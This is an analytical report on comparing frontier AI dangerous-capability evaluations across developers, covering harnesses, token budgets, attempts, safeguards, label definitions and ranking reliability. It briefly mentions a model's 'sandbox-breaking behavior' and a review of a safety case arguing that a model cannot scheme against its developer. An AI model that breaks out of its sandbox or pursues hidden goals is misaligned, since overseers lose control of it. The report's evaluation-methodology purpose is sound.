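thezvi objects more strongly to Anthropic's conclusion on AI research. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic's yardstick is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development. METR has since estimated that AI speeds up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That estimate concerns a later internal model, so it doesn't refute the claim about Mythos 5.2. But thezvi considers the two models reasonably close, and if so there is practically no margin left.

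Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A tester who ran Fable 5.2 on a hacking benchmark would therefore measure a mixture of two models. When Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on rediscovering 1,829 published vulnerabilities, it switched off the safeguards on Opus 5.5. Mythos found 89.6% and Opus found 81.3%, and blocked requests would have made that gap look larger.

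### Google's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the summary of its Argon assessment, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it "cannot rule out" that the model without safeguards is approaching two of these levels. One concerns significant help for people planning high-impact cyberattacks, and the other concerns dangerous biological information.

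Google doesn't claim that Argon has reached or is approaching either level, only that it can't rule this out. Readers could take the statement to mean that Argon falls just short of a level or that it has already passed one, but the difference matters less than it seems because Google has put additional safeguards in place either way.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that Argon doesn't significantly accelerate AI research from start to finish, and that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. The report has separate sections on elicitation for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation, and on independent testing in both areas and in biology.

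### Test conditions side by side

The next table covers OpenAI's Astra card, together with the summaries and quoted results of Anthropic's and Google's assessments. Information marked "Not in summary" may still be in the full report.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Standard Codex for the browser and operating-system tests | Anthropic's own products, with some faults, in the expert exercise | Not in summary |
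| Token budget | Capped on ExploitGym, with no figure in the text | Not in summary | Not in summary |
| Attempts | 5 per task on ExploitBench, 1 and 4 on SRE-Bench | Not in summary | Not in summary |
| Safeguards | Helpful-only versions for Critical biology, Daybreak Blue access for the exploit chart | Off for Opus 5.5 in the vulnerability comparison | Judgement applies to the model without safeguards |
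| Human baseline | 36, 19 and 12 experts on three biology tests | Graders' estimates of working time | Not in summary |
| Outside testers | SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI | UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR for Mythos 5.2 | Used, but not named in summary |
| Left unstated | Tokens and failed attempts in the browser test | The result that would trigger CB-2 | How to interpret some scores, according to thezvi |

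Even within OpenAI's column, the number of attempts varies from test to test. Developers have long done this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a developer that counted a hacking task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, often allowed only one attempt at AI research tasks, and took the most common of 32 answers to biology questions. Each choice may suit its test, but the three results don't reflect equal effort to find the model's limits.

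### Labels that don't translate

The three companies' labels look like positions on a common scale, but each company wrote its own definitions:

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Opus 5.5 | Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats | CB-1: meaningful help with known weapons for people with basic training | May be approaching Uplift Level 1: information that could contribute to severe harm |
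| Cyber | Critical: attacks on well-defended systems without human help | No level in the summary; no sign of novel offensive capabilities | May be approaching Uplift Level 1: significant help with high-impact attacks |

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are close in meaning, although OpenAI uses thresholds on particular tests and Anthropic makes a broader judgement. The cyber labels have little in common. OpenAI's Critical level is defined by what the model can do alone, and Google's level by how much the model helps an attacker. A model that gave attackers significant help by writing convincing fraudulent emails and finding known vulnerabilities, but couldn't break into a hardened browser, would reach Google's level but not OpenAI's.

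The word "critical" is also confusing because OpenAI and Google use it differently. OpenAI reserves it for the upper of its two levels, while Google's framework calls every full threshold a Critical Capability Level. A headline reporting that Astra is "Critical" and Argon is not would be accurate, but readers would need results from both models on the same tasks to know which is better at hacking.

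The meaning of a label can also change within a company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. "Not reached" may therefore refer to different thresholds in a card from the spring and one from the autumn.

### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

An outside body that gives several developers' models the same task can avoid this problem. AISI has done so with The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint (saved version) of the model did so in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

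The finding depended on the token budget, because no model has finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, all three systems would have scored 0 out of 10. A developer could have cited that score as evidence for the false claim that its model can't carry out a long attack alone.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model has the ability, but not to rank the models. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and two equally good systems given ten attempts each would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The improvement between the two Mythos checkpoints may be real, but these results alone don't show it. AISI's simulated network also had no active defenders, so the attack would probably be harder against a company with security staff monitoring its network.

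Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions the more reassuring argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release caused no catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But safeguards, the cost of long runs and a shortage of capable attackers, none of which is permanent, could each have prevented serious harm even if the model is dangerous.

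### From test questions to the laboratory

In biology, a randomised trial provides a more direct check on proxy tests. In mid-2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 could use language models and 76 had only the internet. Four people in the first group (5.2%) completed the series, compared with five in the second (6.6%).

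By then, leading models were already doing well on written biology tests, so the result is a strong reason not to treat such scores as a measure of practical help. The models may still have helped, though. With only nine successes in total, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 6, which would nearly double the completion rate. The novices also had to decide what to ask and which answers to trust, so the results depended on their skill in using the models as well as on the models' knowledge. Newer models might do better, but there is no comparable trial with models from 2026.

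The results were different for written tasks. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a study in which novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity tasks, either with models from 2025 or with only the internet. The novices with models did better, but Clark adds that they were still quite ineffective and that results varied between subjects. The two studies are consistent if models help people much more with knowledge than with manual technique. A similar assumption underlies OpenAI's High tests, which try to measure practical knowledge through written questions. Passing those tests is a reasonable ground for precaution, as OpenAI presents it, but a poor basis for predicting how many novices would succeed.

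### Whether readers can follow the reasoning

Critics often object that developers publish many results and a conclusion without showing how one leads to the other. Samadi examined reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, and argues that the public gets a summary of the company's judgement that outsiders can only partly trace. Accounts of test conditions are particularly incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard and found that none gave a well-developed list of elicitation conditions.

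Six days after publishing the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected its description of one test, changing "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". The correction matters because readers of the first version would have allowed for a much larger gain from a bigger budget than readers of the second.

The criticism is less accurate for some recent work. Anyone can check OpenAI's High verdict in biology against the four scores and their thresholds. Its cyber verdict is harder to check because no number separates Critical from the level below. In AI research, OpenAI gives the score but not always the threshold. For example, Astra found the cause of 32 of 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, which OpenAI describes as below its threshold for High without giving that threshold in the text.

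In 2025, when experts criticised a very short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that a fuller report would appear once per model family. Google published 217 pages on Argon, explaining that faster progress calls for more transparency. Despite the report's length, thezvi found many of its scores impossible to interpret, and noticed that Google changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead.

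Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the card for Mythos Preview. This makes sense because a single number can't capture whether a model replaces an expert. But outsiders can no longer predict what result would change the company's decision, or show afterwards that it changed its standard.

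The strongest defence of withholding detail is security. OpenAI has not published the names of the products Astra broke into or how the attacks worked, because some systems may still be unpatched. It also keeps its detailed biological scenarios private but has shared them with selected outside experts. The security argument is convincing for attack methods, and partly convincing for a harness that makes a model much better at finding vulnerabilities, since publishing it would give attackers the same tool. But an attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing the token limit, the number of attempts or failures, or whether the safeguards were off. Developers could publish those details and let trusted reviewers inspect the rest.

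Such reviews can find real problems. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, or pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes. They found new concerns that affected how far the argument applied and whether decision-makers could rely on it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* asks Anthropic for a similar independent assessment of risk in biology, and for more tests that involve people. The reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test that Anthropic had introduced after May 2026, although the company had released several stronger models since then.

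### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers test conditions in the most detail. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's (2025) template for companies that follow the code covers four main risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The Code requires testers to minimise the risk of under-eliciting the model's capabilities, match the effort that malicious users could realistically make, and use tools and a harness like those the developer expects to be used in practice. The developer must also justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, including its safety margin, and describe its evaluations in a report to the EU's AI Office. The public may get only a summary, so a regulator could check a harness that ordinary readers never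 see.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. They may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must explain in general terms what they removed and why. The law doesn't require them to state the harness, the token budget or the number of attempts.

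New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to keep enough information about their tests for outsiders to repeat them, which in practice would have included the harness. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's. The amended act requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but it has no equivalent of the EU Code's standard for elicitation.

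## Comparing models under matched conditions

None of these rules makes two developers test their models the same way. A tester with access to both models can avoid the problem by rerunning them under conditions the tester controls. The tester can do this in three basic ways, each suited to a different question.

### Three designs

| Design | Question it answers | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
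| One standard harness for every model | Which model does better in this harness? | The harness may suit one model |
| Each model in its best harness | How well does each model do with a good setup? | More tuning gives a higher score |
| Crossed design: every model in every harness | How much does the comparison depend on the harness? | The averages depend on which harnesses the tester includes |

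A standard harness takes little effort to use and is easy to check. But its developers had to debug it with some model, and they are most likely to have fixed the faults that model ran into.

Testing each model in its best harness removes that disadvantage, but choosing the harness on the test tasks inflates the score. Suppose a developer tries five equally good harnesses on 100 tasks, and the model has a 60% chance of solving each task in any of them. By chance, the best of the five scores will average about 66%, while a rival with an equally good model and only one harness will average 60%. The tester can prevent this by choosing the harness on separate tasks. Equalising effort is harder, since a company may spend months tuning its own product while an independent tester spends a day on it. Limiting the number of harnesses or hours of tuning per model helps.

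A crossed design, which runs every model in every harness, shows whether the models' ranking changes with the harness. It is expensive because five models in four harnesses require 20 sets of runs, instead of five with one harness per model. If the harnesses include Claude Code but no other company's native harness, averaging each model's scores across them may favour Claude models.

### Two models in two harnesses

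The scores in this example are invented:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| Model B | 66 | 68 | 67 |
| Average | 63 | 70 | |

Model A scores 60 in harness 1 and 72 in harness 2, while model B scores 66 and 68. B therefore leads by 6 points in harness 1, and A leads by 4 in harness 2. If A's developer publishes its harness 2 score and B's developer publishes its harness 1 score, A appears to lead by 6 points, a lead it doesn't have in either harness. On average, A scores 1 point lower than B, and harness 2 gives scores 7 points higher than harness 1. A's apparent lead is the 7-point difference between harnesses minus the 1-point difference between models. If the developers instead published A's harness 1 score and B's harness 2 score, B would appear to lead by 8 points.

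The table also shows that A gains 12 points from harness 2 while B gains only 2. The effect of the harness depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. A test in one harness can't detect an interaction, and neither can a test in two if a score is missing, as with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter score for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a public leaderboard built from runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Earlier published results allowed few fair comparisons, because only two of the nine benchmarks had scores for four or more of these models in the same harness.

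The leaderboard's software starts the machines, records every call to a model, counts tokens and scores the answers. A harness connects to it through a single function that receives a task and returns an answer, so the software tracks usage and scores answers the same way for every harness.

Three of the nine benchmarks in their main analysis have results from two harnesses. One of these is Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and Browser-Use, which automates a web browser, ranked two leading models differently. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the cost of the whole test:

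| | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42% ($171) | 32% ($736) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% ($246) | 40% ($1,577) |

GPT-5's 5-point lead in SeeAct could be chance. There is stronger evidence that the choice of harness affects the two models differently. GPT-5 scored 10 points lower in Browser-Use than in SeeAct, while Sonnet 4 scored 3 points higher. The 95% interval for this 13-point difference runs from about 2 to 24 if the four scores are treated as independent. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models do better in SeeAct, but their own chart shows GPT-4.1 scoring 36% in Browser-Use and 30% in SeeAct.

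SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, shows how misleading a single standard harness can be. The researchers compared a general-purpose harness with SWE-agent, which has special tools for editing code. Counting different reasoning levels separately, they tested four Claude and five OpenAI configurations:

| | General-purpose harness | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 24% to 46% | 50% to 54% |
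| OpenAI models | 0% to 12% | 44% to 54% |

A tester who used only the general-purpose harness would have reported that every Claude model was far better at repairing code than every OpenAI model, but in SWE-agent, o4-mini at low effort tied with Claude Opus 4.1. The clean split between the companies in the general-purpose harness suggests that something in it worked badly with OpenAI's models on these tasks. OpenAI's models could still use that harness for other work. On CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce the results of scientific papers, o4-mini at high effort scored 36% in it, the same as Opus 4.1.

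SWE-agent scored higher than the general-purpose harness for 11 of 12 configurations, and CORE-Bench's own specialised harness did so for 9 of 12. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

The leaderboard records token use and dollar cost. It marks the configurations on the frontier, meaning that no other configuration, or mixture of configurations, gives higher accuracy for the same number of tokens or dollars. Mixtures count because a user can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the researchers counted tokens, but in only one when they counted dollars.

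Some of the leaderboard's dollar figures are too high because they were calculated at full price for every token, while SWE-agent reuses stored text that the model's provider bills at a discount. The recorded cost for Opus 4.1 was $1,790 in SWE-agent and $478 in the general-purpose harness, but the real difference was probably smaller.

Because of high costs, the researchers ran most configurations only once and did not run every configuration in every harness. They also had to discard one harness, the official few-shot agent for tau-bench, because the worked examples it shows the model included examples from the test itself. They discovered this only by examining the records, after spending about $1,000 on the runs.

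### How much a ranking depends on the harness

With results from several harnesses, a tester can estimate how well a ranking of models would hold up in others. Each result is treated as a sum of separate effects:

```
result = overall average
         + task + model + harness
         + model×task + model×harness + task×harness
         + residual
```

The task effect is how easy a task is for models overall, and the harness effect is how much a harness helps models overall. The model×harness effect is how much more or less a harness helps a particular model than it helps models overall. In the invented example above, the model effects are ±0.5 points and the model×harness effects are ±2.5 points. The residual contains everything else, including luck.

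When two models attempt the same tasks in the same harness, subtracting one score from the other removes the task, harness and task×harness effects, because these are equal for both models. The model effects remain, along with their interactions. For a test with h harnesses and t tasks, the reliability of the model ranking is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model×harness)/h + V(model×task)/t + V(residual)/(h × t)]

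where V is the variance of each effect, a measure of how widely it varies. A reliability of 1 means that the test recovers the lasting differences between models exactly, and 0 means that it doesn't detect them at all.

Suppose that V(model) and V(model×harness) are equal and the other terms are negligible. The reliability is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 with one harness and 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 with four. The number of tasks makes no difference, since more tasks in one harness only measure more precisely how the models perform in that harness. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a test with a reliability of 0.5 ranks two randomly chosen models correctly 75% of the time, and a test with a reliability of 0.8 does so about 85% of the time.

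A buyer choosing between finished products would count the harness effect and its interaction with the model as part of what they want to measure, since both come with the product. The same data would then give a reliability of nearly 1.

### Reliability of existing leaderboards

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues applied this approach to a later, larger set of results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 runs, 54 models (counting each reasoning level as a separate model) and 13 harnesses. They also analysed part of the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks, keeping only the 13 benchmarks with at least three tasks. Because each run either succeeds or fails, their statistical model adds up effects on the log-odds of success instead of on percentage points.

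On the nine main benchmarks, rankings of model-harness pairs had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models themselves had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84. These leaderboards therefore rank the systems they tested reliably, but some rank the underlying models very unreliably.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree under two different harnesses. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online Mind2Web, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58, so rankings on its web tasks might agree moderately well or hardly at all.

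Adding tasks would do little to make model rankings more reliable. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability would rise by at most 0.10 on any benchmark, and on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

More variety helps more. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, if the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general. Their published estimates allow a rough check. On the log-odds scale, the variance is about 0.61 for models, 0.27 for model×benchmark, 0.13 for model×harness and 0.30 for the interaction of all three. With unlimited tasks, the formula, extended to include benchmarks, gives:

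| | One harness | Four harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Nine benchmarks | 0.76 | 0.90 |

On these estimates, going from one benchmark to nine improves the ranking more than going from one harness to four. The model×harness variance is much smaller than the model variance, so the earlier example, which assumed they were equal, was too pessimistic for these leaderboards as a group. But the estimates are uncertain, particularly the one for model×harness.

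Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced selection of tasks would give similar reliability for about $19,000, a saving of 60%. Their headline saving of 83% comes from using only about 14 tasks per benchmark, with a target reliability of 0.71.

They also checked whether their estimates of the models predict results on four other benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the leaderboard scores. Three of these comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the improvement was not statistically conclusive in any of the four.

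The data on harnesses are limited. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, usually one general and one specialised, so two well-made coding harnesses would probably agree better than these figures suggest. Eleven of the 13 harnesses each appeared on only one benchmark. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both harnesses. The dataset has only two models in both harnesses on SWE-bench Verified Mini, although Kapoor and colleagues chart twelve configurations in both. It also includes the tau-bench few-shot agent that they discarded, so the leaked examples may have affected the tau-bench estimate.

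The reliability figures also depend on which models are compared. If the models are all nearly equal, even a good benchmark will rank them unreliably. High reliability shows only that a benchmark ranks models consistently, not that it measures the right ability. Hardy and colleagues also found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which matters when a developer compares a score with a fixed danger threshold.

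### Comparing results task by task

Once two models have attempted the same tasks in the same harness, the best way to compare them is to subtract their results on each task and then average the differences. For n tasks with differences d,

95% interval = average of d ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of d) / √n

In an invented test with 200 tasks, model A solves 140 and model B solves 128, a lead of 6 points for A:

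| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 120 | 20 |
| A fails | 8 | 52 |

Treating the two totals as separate samples gives an interval of −3 to 15 points for A's lead, so B could be better. The paired interval is 1 to 11 points, which is good evidence that A is ahead in this harness. Pairing helps because most tasks are easy or hard for both models. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the difficulty of individual tasks explains about 33% of the variation in results, and lasting differences between models explain only about 3%. Here the two models agree on 172 tasks, and the evidence about which is better comes from the other 28.

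The same method works for comparing harnesses. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment, the formula reproduces the published interval for the difference between Inkling's scores in OpenCode and Pi. In a crossed design, a tester can also calculate the interaction for each task as (A in harness 2 − A in harness 1) − (B in harness 2 − B in harness 1), then average these values across tasks and calculate an interval the same way.

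If each model makes several attempts, the tester should average them for each task before subtracting one model's scores from the other's. Treating ten attempts at 200 tasks as 2,000 independent results would make the confidence interval much too narrow. Tasks from the same software project may also share difficulties, in which case the project is a better unit of analysis than the task.

A paired interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not for the choice of harness. A model can lead by 6 points with a narrow interval in one harness and still be behind in another. With only two or three harnesses, reporting the difference and its interval for each is more informative than a single average.

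### Matching tokens or money

Models run in the same harness can use very different amounts of computing power, even at the same reasoning setting. In the software library behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, "high" meant up to 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't disclose what its settings mean. Higher settings don't reliably improve scores, either. Kapoor and colleagues found that raising the reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

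A tester can give every model the same token limit, which shows how well each model uses a given amount of text. But a large model's tokens usually cost more to produce than a small model's, and models divide text into tokens differently. An equal dollar limit, which lets the cheaper model work longer or make more attempts, is more useful to a buyer and to anyone estimating what an attacker could afford.

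In the Online Mind2Web results, GPT-5 in SeeAct scored 42% at $0.57 per task, and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use scored 40% at $5.26 per task. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this ninefold difference in cost. GPT-5 could make nine attempts for the price of one by Sonnet 4, but the extra attempts would help only if there were a way to identify a correct result.

Dollar comparisons go out of date when prices change, as when the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. A tester who publishes the number of tokens used, including how many were billed at a discount, lets readers recalculate the cost later. The report should state both the spending limit and what each model's run actually cost.

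### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service or partners. Anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so defenders have only those 4 to 7 months to prepare for attackers with the abilities of today's closed models.

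AISI gave the models 70 short cyber tasks and also tested them on simulated networks, including The Last Ones, its 32-step attack:

| | 70 short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5 per task | 10 |
| Limit per attempt | 2.5 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
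| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro only on the short tasks. On the long attack (the bottom right cell), DeepSeek did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which AISI notes was behind the best cyber models when it came out. DeepSeek's lag behind the frontier on that test is therefore more than 7 months.

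GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. Its lag is 4 months if its closest match is a closed model from February and 7 months if the match is Opus 4.5 from November 2025, so a small change in its score could move the estimate by three months. This range is not a margin of error, and AISI doesn't give one for the lag. AISI reports that GLM-5.2 kept up with its closest matches at all four levels of difficulty, but only eight of the tasks were at expert level. Paired differences between GLM-5.2 and each of the older models would show how much better or worse it could be than the model it supposedly matches.

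The tasks and token limits were well matched. AISI also repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 short tasks, and the closest closed models stayed the same. On The Last Ones, though, a smaller token limit might have reduced GLM-5.2's estimated lag from 7 months to 4, because the model progressed about as efficiently as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

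The harness is harder to assess because AISI doesn't name it. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models and thinks this made their scores slightly too low. If the harness was developed mainly with closed models, the bias could be larger. Testing each model in its best harness would be more relevant to judging misuse risk, since attackers can adapt an open-weight model and the software around it. Running each model in both AISI's harness and one tuned for GLM-5.2 would show how much of the lag comes from the harness.

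Giving each model the same budget in dollars instead of tokens would also favour the open-weight models. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so DeepSeek could make about 45 attempts for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt. Extra attempts are useful to an attacker, who can often tell whether an attack has worked. But these costs are based on advertised prices and on tasks that were easy for both models. On The Last Ones, more attempts would help only if some of them got past the point where the model usually stalls.

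AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag may have narrowed since, but the two ranges overlap and the new one is based on two models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used outside data to put the general gap between open and closed models at 4 to 8 months. That figure is consistent with the cyber estimate but doesn't test it, because the figure isn't specific to cyber tasks.

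The lag is also weak evidence of how far open-weight models trail the newest closed models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen, and both came out in April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2. For the lag to stay between 4 and 7 months, an open-weight model would have to match them between August and November. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, in which the open-weight Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading US models. Converting that result into months would require knowing which older closed model Kimi K3 matches.

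## Comparing published results that cannot be rerun

Most readers can't repeat a test. The harness may be private, the developer may have withdrawn the model, or the test may cost too much to run. Readers then have to compare two published scores using the reports' descriptions of how each was produced.

### What a report has to disclose

Two proposals set out what that information should be. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Zhang and colleagues, who want harnesses to be disclosed on leaderboards, propose a "Harness Card" for agent tests on any subject, with fields for seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance.

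| | STREAM | Harness Card |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, tools and a description of the harness | Detailed fields, such as error format, context trimming and stopping rule |
| Budget | Limit on tokens or time | Limits on time, steps and context, but not on total tokens |
| Attempts | Number of runs, with a margin of error | Retry policy only |
| Model | Exact version and active safeguards | Not covered |
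| Scoring | Answer format, answer key and reliability of the graders | How the harness checks its output |
| Interpretation | Human baseline and the scores that would indicate danger | Not covered |

STREAM and the Harness Card each leave out details that the other covers. A report could fully satisfy STREAM without explaining what the harness discards when the context fills up. A completed Harness Card could omit the number of attempts, which can change a score more than most harness features. The card also has no field for the maximum length of a model's reply, so Zhang and colleagues used a separate table of model settings to report that they capped every reply in their experiment at 4,096 tokens.

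STREAM also covers whether testers tried other conditions. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with an invented model that scores 47.3% normally, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% with that harness, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. Because the last step changes both the budget and the number of attempts, even this example doesn't show which of them produced the final 11 points.

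Three of STREAM's developers later graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Between them, the reports met 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full. None met any of the other seven, which include full details of elicitation, an example question, and a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the grades describe reporting practice in spring 2025 and don't measure how well companies follow the standard.

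The same review shows how much it can matter when a report leaves out the answer format. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which one answer per question was correct. SecureBio, which built the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If another developer reported 44% without naming the format, a reader could easily conclude that its model was worse than o3, even though o3 also scored 44% in the harder format.

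Zhang and colleagues haven't graded existing reports against their card. A tester who uses a public harness can cover much of it by naming the harness and its version. Anthropic came close with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of the system card. The model ran in Terminus 2, the benchmark's public harness, with a budget of 1 million tokens per task and five attempts at each of 89 tasks. Anthropic also disclosed the machine resources and warned that OpenAI had used a specialised harness for its GPT-5.4 score. A tester who uses a private harness must complete the full card or let an outside reviewer inspect the harness. McCaslin and colleagues allow the second option for details that would be dangerous to publish.

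### A procedure for two published claims

Once the conditions are known, a reader can compare two scores in five steps:

1. Confirm that both tests used the same tasks, in the same version.
2. List the differences in harness, outside help, budget, attempts and scoring.
3. Work out which score each difference raises, and by how much if anyone has measured it.
4. Look for an anchor model, one that both testers ran.
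5. State a difference, a range, or that the results are not comparable.

The first step is to check whether both results used the same version of the benchmark, which is often enough to show that they can't be compared directly. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 83.1% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench and 33.8% on version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. The model and the product had the same names both times, but the tasks in version 3.0 were much harder.

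Small updates are more misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 in Codex and 39.9% on version 4.0 in another tester's harness. Between those versions, Terminal-Bench removed 8 of its 74 tasks and fixed 19 others. The latest models always solved two of the removed tasks. Even if Sol had failed the other six, removing all eight would have raised its score by only about 1 point. The remaining 4 or 5 points could come from the repairs, the longer time limit, the harness or luck, and the published scores aren't enough to separate these.

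In the third step, some differences affect scores in an obvious direction. Using more tokens usually raises a score, as does counting the best of several attempts, while active safeguards can lower it. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ only in their safeguards, but Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. R&D World (2026) attributes the gap to Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8.

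Whether a harness will raise or lower a model's score is harder to predict. Models often do better in their native harness, but GPT-5.5 did better in Claude Code than in Codex on the office tasks in PolyWorkBench. The effect can also be large. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which automated changes to the harness raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

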